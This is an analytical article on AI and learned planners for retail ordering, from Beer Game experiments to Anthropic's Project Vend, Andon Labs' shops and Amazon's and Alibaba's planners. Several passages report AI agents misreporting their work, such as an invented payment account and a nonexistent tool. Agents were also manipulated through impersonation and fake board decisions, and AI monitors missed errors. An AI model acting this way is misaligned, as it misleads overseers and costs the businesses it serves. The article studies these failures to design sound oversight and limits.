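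The average is also a poor summary of how the students did. The eleven teams that the researchers counted in the 20-week game had costs from 696 to 8,785, and four of them accounted for 76% of the total. GPT-5 mini without aids averaged 2,142, which was 33% below the student average but above the median team's 1,735. Seven of the eleven teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini.

The researchers left out a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920. This favoured the students, because including that team would raise their average cost sixfold, to about 20,350. Any percentage based on an average that one team can change this much is unreliable.

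Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier experiments with people. At one university, the variance of the human teams' orders averaged 8,434, but the median was only 20.5. The medians for language-model agents ranged from 12.3 to 23.1, so typical agents and typical people were fairly close on that measure. A few disastrous human teams accounted for the enormous difference in the averages.

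Average costs matter because disasters cost money and a planner's job is to avoid them. The best agents do well on this measure. Qwen-3 4B had a lower average cost in the 20-week game than all but one student team. But the variation among students is between different people, and a company can find out which of its buyers are good and keep them. GPT-5 mini's good and bad runs came from the same agent with the same instructions, so a company can't choose the better one.

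### What a simple rule would cost

The models' advantage over students matters less if an ordinary formula beats them both. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) notes that the best policy for a chain with these kinds of costs is an order-up-to rule, a result that dates from 1960. Long and colleagues observed that the newer models often applied this rule unprompted, but don't report what the rule itself would cost in their game.

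A rough calculation suggests that it would do very well. Players in the classroom game usually start with 12 cases each. If every player waits three weeks for beer and keeps its order-up-to level fixed, each orders exactly what its customer has just ordered. When demand rises from 4 to 8 cases a week, each player's stock falls by 4 cases a week for three weeks, from 12 to zero, and stays there. No player owes a case at any point, and the total cost is 156 however long the game lasts.

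The rule looks better here than it otherwise would because the starting stock of 12 cases is exactly enough. If beer takes four weeks to arrive instead, all four players end up short, and the shortages accumulate down the chain because the rule never makes them up. The cost is then about 470 over 20 weeks, still less than the best language-model agents' 652, and about 670 over 25 weeks, still less than the trained model's 952.

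These figures depend on the assumed starting stock, and the rule benefits because demand in the game changes only once. A less suitable rule could also do much worse, like the kitchen shops' forecast that turned a 10% rise in demand into a triple order. But Jiang and colleagues tested a rule that follows recent demand and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect, whereas their language-model agents increased the variance of orders by 74% to 82% along the chain. A study that claims an advance in supply planning should include such a rule.

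In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested ordering methods on 1,320 cases they built, each with a single shop and a single product. They scored each method by its profit as a share of the most the shop could conceivably earn. An order-up-to rule with a cap on order size scored 0.445, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash, deciding alone, scored 0.494. The best result, 0.538, came from letting the model see the rule's recommendation and change it.

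When demand varied around a steady average, the rule scored 0.802 and the model 0.653, partly because the model sometimes treated random variation as a real change. The model did better when demand was clearly rising or falling. Its advantage was largest when a quarter of all orders never arrived. In those cases it scored 0.353 and the rule 0.154, because the rule kept counting the lost orders as stock on its way. An order-up-to rule would have made the same error with the toothbrushes in Target Canada's problem area. A company could fix much of this by adding a line to the rule that writes off badly overdue orders. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept their rule simple, so their results don't show how the model would compare with a well-maintained planning system.

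They also found a weakness that doesn't show up in the Beer Game, where costs never change. A shop should hold more stock when a lost sale costs more. The model had stock left over in 74% of periods when a lost sale cost as much as holding an unsold item for one period, and in 76% when it cost 19 times as much. With the rule, the share rose from 47% to 60%. For the water filters, the company was entitled to choose between a one-in-twenty and a one-in-a-hundred risk of running out, and an agent that barely responds to that choice is making it for the company.

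Baek and colleagues also gave a class of 69 participants the rule's recommendation and let them choose the final order. The participants scored 0.466 on three test cases, close to the language model's 0.482 with the same recommendation. The Beer Game students had no such help, and the contest would be fairer if they had.

It may be better to use a language model to write the ordering rule than to place the orders. In *SabreAgent* (2026), a model designs the rule in advance, and the rule then places the orders. This approach scored 0.631 on the same test cases. The comparison with the earlier attempts is imperfect because *SabreAgent* used a different model, and the researchers chose their final design using practice cases from some of the same families of demand patterns as the test cases. But a finished rule need not vary from run to run, and a buyer can check it before it places any orders.

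### What the game leaves out

Every Beer Game agent has correct stock records. The agents never face problems like Nike's duplicate orders or Target Canada's wrong case sizes, and their suppliers never send the wrong goods. The game has one product at a fixed price, and its customers wait as long as it takes, whereas many customers in a real shop would buy another brand.

The models may also have had an advantage over the students. Their instructions named the Beer Distribution Game, which decades of textbooks and articles describe, including the step in demand from 4 cases to 8. The models have probably learned from some of these texts. A model that recognises the game could prepare for the step before it happens or, in the runs with constant demand, expect a step that never comes. Testing the agents on an unfamiliar product with a different demand pattern would show how much recognising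 the game affects the results.

The three models in the reliability tests date from 2025, and the much more capable models now available may well order better. Jiang and colleagues found that models built for longer reasoning had a lower median variance than simpler related models, but orders still grew more variable up the chain by about the same proportion.

The agents in these experiments are easy to supervise because they could only choose a quantity. A spending cap can block an order for 10,000 cases, but it doesn't prevent an agent with email access from making a supplier a promise that the company has to keep.

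## Language-model agents buying stock for real shops

For about a month in the spring of 2025, a language-model agent ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Unlike the agents in the Beer Game, it could talk to its customers, and its largest loss came from prices it offered them.

*Project Vend* describes a shop that Anthropic set up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder, and answered customers on Slack. It had instructions to make a profit and not to order much more than the shop could hold, about 30 of each product in storage.

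Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so Andon's staff did the buying. They also stocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler. Orders depended on them, but the agent could set prices and offer discounts on its own.

### Why the shop lost money

Claudius kept track of its stock and asked for more when a product ran low, so it could do basic replenishment. But the shop's net worth fell over the month, most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and then sold them for less than they had cost. It made other errors too, for different reasons:

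| What Claudius did | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them | Missing information that it could have looked up |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online | Judgement |
| Kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge beside it had the same drink free | Judgement |
| Told customers to pay into an account that it had invented | Record-keeping: it made up a detail instead of checking it |
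| Handed out discount codes and gave away goods, including a tungsten cube | Persuasion by customers |
| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Poor tools for memory, and more persuasion |

The second column is an interpretation of Anthropic's account, and several errors, including the discounts, had more than one cause. An employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item the shop buys for $2.00 and normally sells for $2.50 brings in $1.88, a loss of about 12 cents. Claudius agreed but later went back to discounting. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too likely to grant requests, which better memory alone would not fix.

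A guardrail that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the losses on the cubes and the free goods, whatever customers wrote. Having a person make the purchases did not prevent these losses. The person buying a cube for the shop can see what it costs but may not know what price the agent has offered a customer.

### Better tools and compulsory checks

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It also had a database of customers, suppliers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. When somebody requested a new product, its instructions made it research the price and delivery time before answering.

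The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most useful changes, although it raised prices and lengthened delivery times. That is plausible, because the cube prices in the first phase failed because the agent had not done this research. But Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, so its figures can't separate their effects. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

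According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's vending-machine agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help. By then Andon had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and had tried six language models. Total sales came to just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine.

### An agent as manager

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Anthropic added Seymour, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently.

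However, Seymour approved about eight times as many requests as it refused, or at least 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. As an invented example, suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 a month, which cost it $300. With 80% fewer discounts and three times the refunds, it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which would cost $340. A manager who counted only discounts could report a success while the shop gave away more money. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour.

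Seymour also missed errors that a supervisor should catch. A staff member proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent noticed that American law has banned such contracts since 1958, and they dropped the plan only after another staff member told them. Seymour was also unreliable at simple arithmetic. In one message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

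Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss about one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss exactly the same errors. Asking a model 100 times in the Beer Game had a similar weakness, since the extra answers could repeat the same mistake.

A supervisor also needs information that doesn't come through the agent it supervises. When the Wall Street Journal tested the system in its newsroom, Claudius passed on a fake board decision suspending Seymour's authority, and Seymour accepted it, according to a passage from the newspaper posted on Hacker News. Only a check with the real board would have shown that the decision was fake, though a different model might have been more suspicious.

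Andon uses AI supervision in a more limited way. Separate agents read short, overlapping stretches of the shop agents' messages and report anything suspicious to people. Because these monitors see so little context, they often can't tell whether a statement is true, and a reasoning model therefore reviews longer records afterwards. In one case, an agent running on GPT-5 told Andon's staff that it used a tool to fill Amazon shopping carts, and gave the tool's name and inputs, but the tool did not exist. A program that checked such claims against the list of installed tools would catch these inventions more reliably than another language model. Andon's report gives no count of the errors its monitors caught or missed.

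Adding another agent worked better when the agents had different jobs. Anthropic put a third agent, Clothius, in charge of custom clothing and gifts, and it made a profit on many of these items. Claudius could then concentrate on food and drink.

### Orders that a person stopped

The final human step mattered most when a customer had already deceived the agent. Somebody at one of Andon's sites copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody bought the laptops, because a person still had to place the order. When a customer pretended to have a $1 million budget, an agent wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms, but human review stopped it.

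Purchase approval did less to control what agents promised customers. One agent announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When somebody questioned its finances, the agent told Andon that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 against revenue of $40. It still described the customer's $1,000 as a cash injection, apparently overlooking that he had paid with store credit. The agent then cancelled orders.

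The customers were joking, and the $493,000 was the agent's own estimate. In an ordinary company, though, a buyer might insist on the price, which would raise the legal question of whether the company must honour it. A limit on outgoing payments won't stop an agent from giving away credit, so credits and discounts need their own limits.

*Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, calls the safety gained by keeping humans in the loop "a mirage". The MacBooks suggest otherwise, at least in a business small enough for someone to check every purchase. A buyer with 2.4 seconds per order might well have missed them. Waiting for people also causes problems. When Andon's staff were slow to issue some refunds, the supervising agent filled its records with warnings of a "nuclear payment" crisis and created many useless tasks.

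### A boutique in San Francisco

Before Project Vend, Andon had tested models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, which now has a second version. By April 2026, Andon considered real vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to a post quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In June, its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent at Anthropic's office. His assessment is not independent, because Andon operates the agent and, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, its main customers are AI companies. Still, Andon had been frank about its losses the previous August, and it chose a harder test next.

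That test was Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the store's thirteenth day, Luna wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval. An agent's description of its own authority is weak evidence, as the imaginary Amazon tool shows, but this one is believable because Luna had a corporate credit card.

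Luna kept ordering candles, in every size and scent. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish summary of a New York Times report. An order-up-to rule would stop repeat orders of a candle that hadn't sold, but not orders for new scents, because each new product starts with no stock. A company would need a spending limit for candles as a whole.

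The store had lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Rent comes to about $250 a day, and one shop assistant working eight hours at the average staff wage of $23 an hour costs another $184. If the $500 is total sales, only $66 would remain to pay for the goods, so the store could pay no more than about $4 for a mug that it sells for $28. If the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods, the estimate is reasonable. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

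Andon's staff still did a good deal for the store, including obtaining the permits, formally employing the workers and sorting out their pay when Luna cancelled a shift. Luna also changed its weekend staffing after the team discussed it, but other scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna's memory was still a problem in August. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee for lateness only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written. For the same reason, a company's purchasing limits are safer in the ordering software, where they apply whether or not the agent remembers them.

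### A café without a stove

In mid-April 2026, Andon also opened a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent using Google's Gemini, in charge. By May, the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, according to an AP report in The Durango Herald. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the spending is weak evidence about Mona's purchasing. Later results don't support the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, though a large chain could spread that cost over far more sales.

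In the first week, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these details from Andon's account. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

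That shelf would only hold bad orders, so it can't show how often Mona made them. But these errors are better evidence about purchasing than the tungsten cubes, because no customer talked the agent into them. Mona lacked information about the kitchen and bought too much of some things the café did use. A limit on order size might have caught the napkins, but it would probably have missed the eggs, since 120 is a normal quantity for a café that can cook them. A list of approved ingredients drawn from the menu would have blocked the eggs.

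According to Sprudge, a coffee news site, Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the bakery's order deadline on others, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. A standing order for a modest number of loaves, which the bakery would fill unless told otherwise, would have kept sandwiches on sale when the agent missed the deadline.

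## Handing over ordering in steps: Amazon and Alibaba

Andon Labs gave its shop agent Luna a corporate credit card and observed what it bought. Amazon and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which had far more to lose, handed over ordering gradually. At both companies, software first gave buyers recommendations they could ignore, and only later made decisions they could no longer freely change.

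### Amazon's buyers take their hands off the wheel

Amazon's vendor managers each bought from particular suppliers. The vendor manager for Tide detergent, for example, worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders. In 2012 Amazon's senior managers began asking whether software could do this work. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz describes what followed in his book *Always Day One*, excerpted in TheWrap as *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*.

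Amazon began with forecasting. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, found that textbook methods worked on perhaps 1,000 products but failed on those that sold only occasionally. Amazon had 20 million products. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the result with what Amazon's staff had done. Once the predictions were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the software that vendor managers used every day, but the managers still made the decisions.

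In 2015 the programme became Hands off the Wheel, and Amazon expected vendor managers to let the system do the ordering. Senior managers set high targets for the share of decisions made without human intervention. They discouraged manual changes, some of which needed approval from a category manager, who ran a whole line of products. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, told Kantrowitz that she and her colleagues lost much of their freedom to decide what to order, even before big holidays. The programme eventually also covered pricing, inventory planning, and parts of marketing and negotiation.

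Requiring approval for changes makes sense if buyers often make good orders worse. The target is harder to defend because it measures how much authority the software has rather than how well it orders. A manager who spots a bad order has to choose between correcting it and meeting the target. Target Canada's analysts faced a similar choice when they found that switching off replenishment improved their figures.

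A second excerpt, TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, reports that vendor managers became auditors. When the software made a mistake, they looked for the faulty input behind it instead of typing in a better quantity. At one point the system produced no forecasts for some basic clothes, including white socks. Herbrich ordered a review, which found 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings. Forecasts returned to normal after Amazon standardised the colours.

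Many vendor managers moved into jobs developing new products and programmes. One former employee knew of product categories where a team of 12 had shrunk to three within two years. Amazon (2020), summarising an article that Kantrowitz wrote for Harvard Business Review, said the purpose was to reassign people, not eliminate jobs. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon’s automation goes white collar* reported that the retail team had shrunk and algorithms had replaced people. Both can be true, since a team also shrinks when its members transfer. Kantrowitz relied on LinkedIn profiles and a few interviews, which can't show how many people left Amazon.

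He also gives no measurements of whether the software ordered better than the buyers did. Amazon's researchers have published some measurements of later systems, but these compare one kind of software with another.

### Training a planner on old sales

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained an ordering planner by reinforcement learning, a method in which software makes decisions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Doing this with real orders would be slow and expensive. The researchers instead replayed the recorded demand, prices and costs of 80,000 products, week by week, and let the planner choose new orders. A program kept track of the stock that would have resulted and scored each week by its cash flow:

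cash flow = price × units sold − unit cost × units ordered

An order costs money in the week the planner places it and earns money only when customers buy the goods, so the planner has to maximise total profit over many weeks. Every step in calculating that profit is simple arithmetic, so the researchers could work out how a small change in each of the planner's internal settings would have changed the profit, and adjust all the settings accordingly.

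Replay depends on the large assumption that demand, prices and delivery times would have been the same whatever the planner ordered. If that holds, one set of records is enough to test any number of planners.

The researchers trained the planner on 104 weeks of data and tested it on the last 19 weeks of the period. In the test that started from a typical stock position, it earned 79% of what a planner with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. A standard order-up-to rule earned 65%, and the same rule with a simple adjustment for lead times earned 74%. Nearly two-thirds of the planner's improvement over the standard rule was therefore possible without reinforcement learning.

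### What happened with real orders

In the 26-week live trial, Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the learned planner or the existing system, which used the standard rule. Stock fell by 12%, with a margin of error of six percentage points, and they could not distinguish the change in revenue from zero. This is good evidence that the planner reduced stock, but weaker evidence that it lost no sales, because random variation could have masked a small loss. The trial also does not show whether the learned planner would have beaten the adjusted rule.

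Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) reported that trial again, along with two newer ones, in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*. They call the company only "a large e-retailer", but *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024), another Amazon paper, identifies it as Amazon.

| Change compared with the existing system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
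|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow score | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The first column describes the same trial as *Deep Inventory Management*, and its 15.2% is within the earlier margin of error. The 31.1% increase in orders is more puzzling, because sales stayed the same and the extra units would have filled the warehouses if suppliers had delivered them all. Perhaps suppliers failed to deliver many of them, which the first planner's training had not allowed for.

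The planner in the second and third trials had learned from a more realistic replay, in which suppliers sometimes sent only part of an order or split it into several shipments. It raised both sales and the cash-flow score. Before the third trial, replay had predicted that the planner would hold about as much stock as the existing system, and in the trial it held 3.3% more. A close prediction made before a trial is a better reason to trust replay than a good score on old data.

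Nearly all the researchers worked at Amazon, and companies have less reason to publish trials that fail. Random assignment guards against bias within each trial, but not against selective reporting of trials.

### When replay misleads

When sales records leave out lost sales, a replay can make the wrong planner look better. Suppose the chain of kitchen shops could get only 60 water filters a day last year, although customers wanted 100, so its records show sales of 60. In a replay, a planner that orders 60 a day never runs out and has nothing left over, while one that orders 100 appears to have 40 left over each day. The chain would therefore choose the first planner and repeat last year's shortage.

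Madeka and colleagues corrected for this with visits to product pages:

estimated demand = recorded sales + purchase rate × page views while out of stock

If 1,000 people view a filter while it is in stock and 50 of them buy it, the purchase rate is 5%. If another 400 people view it after it sells out, estimated demand rises by 20. A physical shop has no count of people who looked at an empty shelf, but it can record when the shelf emptied. If the filters sold out halfway through the day after 60 sales, demand for the full day was probably nearer 120.

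Replay also misleads when a new planner's orders would have changed what suppliers did. A supplier that can make 150 filters a day may deliver an order for 100 on time and an order for 1,000 a week late. Replay with last year's delivery times would show both arriving on the same day, making large, infrequent orders look better than they are. Madeka and colleagues assumed that suppliers always delivered in full and warned that errors like this could make one planner's advantage over another meaningless.

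Andaz and colleagues partly addressed the problem by training a model on purchase orders for 250,000 products to predict how much of an order of any size would arrive, and when. In replays using this model, a planner trained with realistic deliveries scored 18% above the standard rule, while one trained without them scored 10% above it. During the third live trial, they also checked whether the delivery forecasts were less accurate for the new planner's orders and found no clear difference. A supplier might still respond differently once the planner controls all of its business, perhaps by adding a production line or giving priority to another customer.

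Replay is weakest for resources that products share, such as warehouse space. The 80,000 products provide 80,000 demand histories, but a warehouse that ran out of space last November provides only one history of its available space. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* therefore trains its planner on invented capacity limits as well as real ones.

### Alibaba makes the recommendation final

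Alibaba's buyers could once ignore the recommendations they received from software. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose recommendations are final. The system combines reinforcement learning with fictitious play, a game-theory technique in which each player expects the other to keep behaving as it has so far. Here the other player is the supplier. The planner learns how order size affects the delivery time and the share of the order that arrives, which addresses the weakness of replay that Amazon's researchers later encountered.

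Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that the system could outperform buyers during severe disruption, partly because it did not overreact as people did. This is plausible, since panic orders drive up costs in the Beer Game. But the finding covers only a subset of products during the pandemic shortages, and three of the study's four authors worked for Alibaba. The software couldn't manage products with frequent promotions and price changes by itself, because someone had to coordinate the orders with marketing. Suppliers sometimes had inside information that they would share only with a person.

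The first system also needed a separate model for each group of similar products, so Alibaba used conventional forecasting and optimisation for much of its range. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a single model that replaced both. They first had to stop the learning software from making obvious blunders, which they did by building the order-up-to rule into it:

order = learned target − stock on hand and on order (or zero, if that is negative)

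The software calculates the target from recent sales and forecasts. For the water filters, it might multiply recent sales of 100 a day by a weight of 12 and a forecast of 110 by a weight of 9, then add a constant of 150, which gives a target of 2,340. If 2,220 filters are already on hand or on order, it orders 120 more.

In a test on old data, the same learning method without this structure ran out of stock on 10 percentage points more days and held goods six days longer. But the structure isn't a guardrail, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the software could in principle still learn to order any quantity.

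Alibaba started using the planner in July 2024, on 10% of its imported products. Stock of these products fell by 9.5 days' worth of sales compared with the other 90%, and they ran out slightly less often. In April 2025 the company extended the planner to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Stock then fell by only one day's worth of sales for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no clear change in how often products ran out. By October 2025 the planner controlled everything Alibaba itself sold on its Tmall site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

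The first result was much larger partly because Alibaba had chosen problem products with room for improvement. Some products have too much stock because of a temporary setback, such as a cancelled promotion, and would have recovered under the old system too. Comparing them with products that had no such setback makes their recovery look like the planner's effect. A company that used this pilot to forecast its savings would have arrived at a figure that was far too high.

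The later figures have a different weakness, because they compare the new planner with a simulation of what the old system would have ordered. Alibaba used a simulation because all imported products had moved to the new planner, leaving none for comparison. The company estimates that the planner reduced its stock by 350 million RMB, which saves about 13.3 million RMB a year in financing costs, or a little under $2 million. If the planner overbought by 1% of Alibaba's 5 billion RMB of stock and the company sold the surplus at 27% below cost, the loss would cancel the year's saving.

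### A route with five stages

Neither company published a complete set of rules for moving from one stage to the next. The table combines what they did with precautions based on the earlier failures.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Result that sends the planner back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Beats both the current method and a well-adjusted simple rule on data it did not train on, even with pessimistic assumptions about lost sales and deliveries | The advantage disappears under those assumptions: redesign the planner |
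| Shadow run | Produces a valid order every day from live data, for long enough to judge the results | Orders based on missing or wrong records: repair the data and start the run again |
| Approval of each order | Buyers catch errors planted to test them and find few serious errors by the planner | A serious error that the shadow run should have revealed: return to the shadow run |
| Limited authority | Cuts total costs in a randomised trial that covers a busy season, without more empty shelves | An order that gets past a limit, or a loss above an agreed sum: restore approval for every order |
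| Wider authority | Keeps outperforming a group of products left on the old method | Worse results than that group for two review periods: return to the earlier limits |

The company should write down these conditions before it starts and name the person who will apply them, because Target's test in three stores had no condition that could stop the launch. The company can also withdraw the planner from one group of products and keep using it for the rest.

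A shadow run has to last longer than people expect. With a lead time of 20 days, only about eight of the 28 daily orders in a four-week run would arrive before it ended. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) notes that at Amazon, too, a change in buying takes weeks to affect revenue. The company should also keep a simulated stock record in which the planner's own orders arrive, so that its early mistakes affect its later orders.

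During the approval stage, buyers may approve every order without checking it. The company can test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue and blocking them from reaching suppliers. If buyers miss most of them, a clean approval record is little evidence that the planner orders well.

The live trial needs enough products to give a precise result. Amazon's margin of error was six percentage points with 10,000 products. With 400 similar products over the same period, it would be about five times as wide, or 30 points, and the trial could detect only a very large change. Small companies may have to run a longer trial or settle for a planner whose rule a buyer can check.

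If a company can't assign products at random, it can compare similar ones instead. The Chinese retailer JD.com did this in a 30-day trial in September 2025, choosing comparison products with similar demand and stock turnover (*ORPR*, 2025). Matching can't account for differences that nobody measured, such as an unusually reliable supplier.

Alibaba aims to retrain its planner about every six weeks. Each retrained model can order differently, and no company could test eight models a year for a full season each. A reasonable compromise is to run each new model on past data, compare its orders with the old model's for a few days, and have a buyer examine the largest differences.

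### How many good orders are enough?

Suppose a company defines a failure as an order that costs more than $5,000 to put right, and sees none in 30 trials. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the rate p at which 30 clean trials in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of 9.5%, so the planner could still fail about once in ten orders. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one of them fails.

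The same arithmetic applies to the buyers. Somebody who catches all of 20 planted errors might still miss up to 14% of such errors.

A company that sends 1,500 orders a day would have its 3,000 trials in two days, which is obviously too soon. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and orders that share a forecast are not. If the forecast wrongly doubles demand on Tuesday night, hundreds of orders are wrong together. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect:

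effective number of trials = number of orders ÷ (1 + (orders per day − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how much more likely one order is to fail when another order on the same day fails. If it is zero, the 3,000 orders count as 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 0.1%. If it is 0.01, they count as about 188 trials, and the bound rises to 1.6%. If it is 1, all of a day's orders succeed or fail together, and the 3,000 orders count as only two trials.

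Counting days is therefore safer than counting orders when the worry is a bad forecast. To show with 95% confidence that a day with a bad forecast happens less than once a year, a company would need about 1,095 consecutive days, or three years, without one. Replay can supply many of those days, though only under past conditions. Deliberate tests with a missing sales file or a tenfold error in demand also help, because they show how the planner handles a fault before a real one occurs. But no practical trial can rule out rare failures, so the company also has to limit the damage any one failure can do.

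### Limits that the planner cannot change

An obvious first step is to limit the value of each order. If a filter costs $20, the usual order for 107 comes to $2,140, and the company might let the planner spend up to $5,000 per order. When demand rises by 10%, the order-up-to rule produces an order for 320 filters, or $6,400. The system should send that order to a buyer as an exception rather than cut it to $5,000, because the rise in demand may be real.

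A limit per order doesn't control the total. If the planner orders $5,000 of filters every day for 20 days, it has committed the company to $100,000 before the first delivery arrives, when the company normally has about $40,000 on order. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total value of open orders with each supplier, perhaps $50,000 here. This second limit also prevents the planner from avoiding the first by splitting a large order into small ones.

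A company can limit which products the planner orders, to keep it away from decisions it handles badly. The planner might start with products that sell steadily, keep well and arrive quickly, while buyers continue to order new products and those with frequent promotions. The company can also restrict the planner to approved suppliers, beginning with those that accept cancellations.

These limits belong in the ERP system, which can check every order before it goes out. The planner should have its own user account that can create orders only for the listed products and suppliers, and cannot change prices, supplier records or the limits. A second limit in units is useful because, if the ERP system lists the filter at $2 by mistake, a $5,000 limit will allow an order for 2,500 filters.

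Limits written into a language model's instructions are much weaker than the same limits enforced by the ERP system, because the model has to interpret them alongside the rest of its input. Claudius agreed to stop offering discounts and started again within days. A check in the ERP system, like the spending cap in the Beer Game, blocks an oversized order regardless of why the model placed it.

Amazon now sells tools with similar controls. Its assistant for independent sellers can restock products within limits the seller sets, and it records every action, according to Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*. The seller's permissions determine whether the assistant recommends an action or carries it out, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation*. In November, Amazon's cloud business introduced agents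 that buy software for companies. A company sets the agents' budget, the categories they may buy from and which purchases need a person's approval, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*. Software is easier to start with than stock because a company can often pay for a month and cancel.

### Macy's moves beyond its pilot

The American department store chain Macy's is at one of these transitions. *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* (Stroh, 2026) reports that Tom Edwards, the chain's operating and finance chief, said on an earnings call on 10 September 2026 that an AI "forecast overlay" for replenishment was moving from a pilot to wider use. Judging by its name, the software adjusts an existing forecast and does not write purchase orders. If Macy's replenishment system orders automatically from that forecast, the overlay still helps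 determine what is ordered, and limits on how far it can move the forecast matter as much as limits on the orders.

Macy's wants to have more products in stock and use its inventory more efficiently. It has to judge the two together, because a planner can achieve the first just by buying more. A rollout that begins in September soon runs into Christmas, so if sales rise, the season, the products and the software could all be responsible. Macy's could isolate the software's effect by leaving a random tenth of its replenished products on the old forecast until January.

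## When people may overrule the planner

Amazon discouraged its buyers from changing the software's orders, and Alibaba made its system's orders final. Most companies still let people override the planner by changing its forecast or order. Field studies have compared these overrides with what the software would have done alone. Overrides raised profits in one experiment and lowered them in another, so a company has to decide which ones to allow.

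### Changing a forecast

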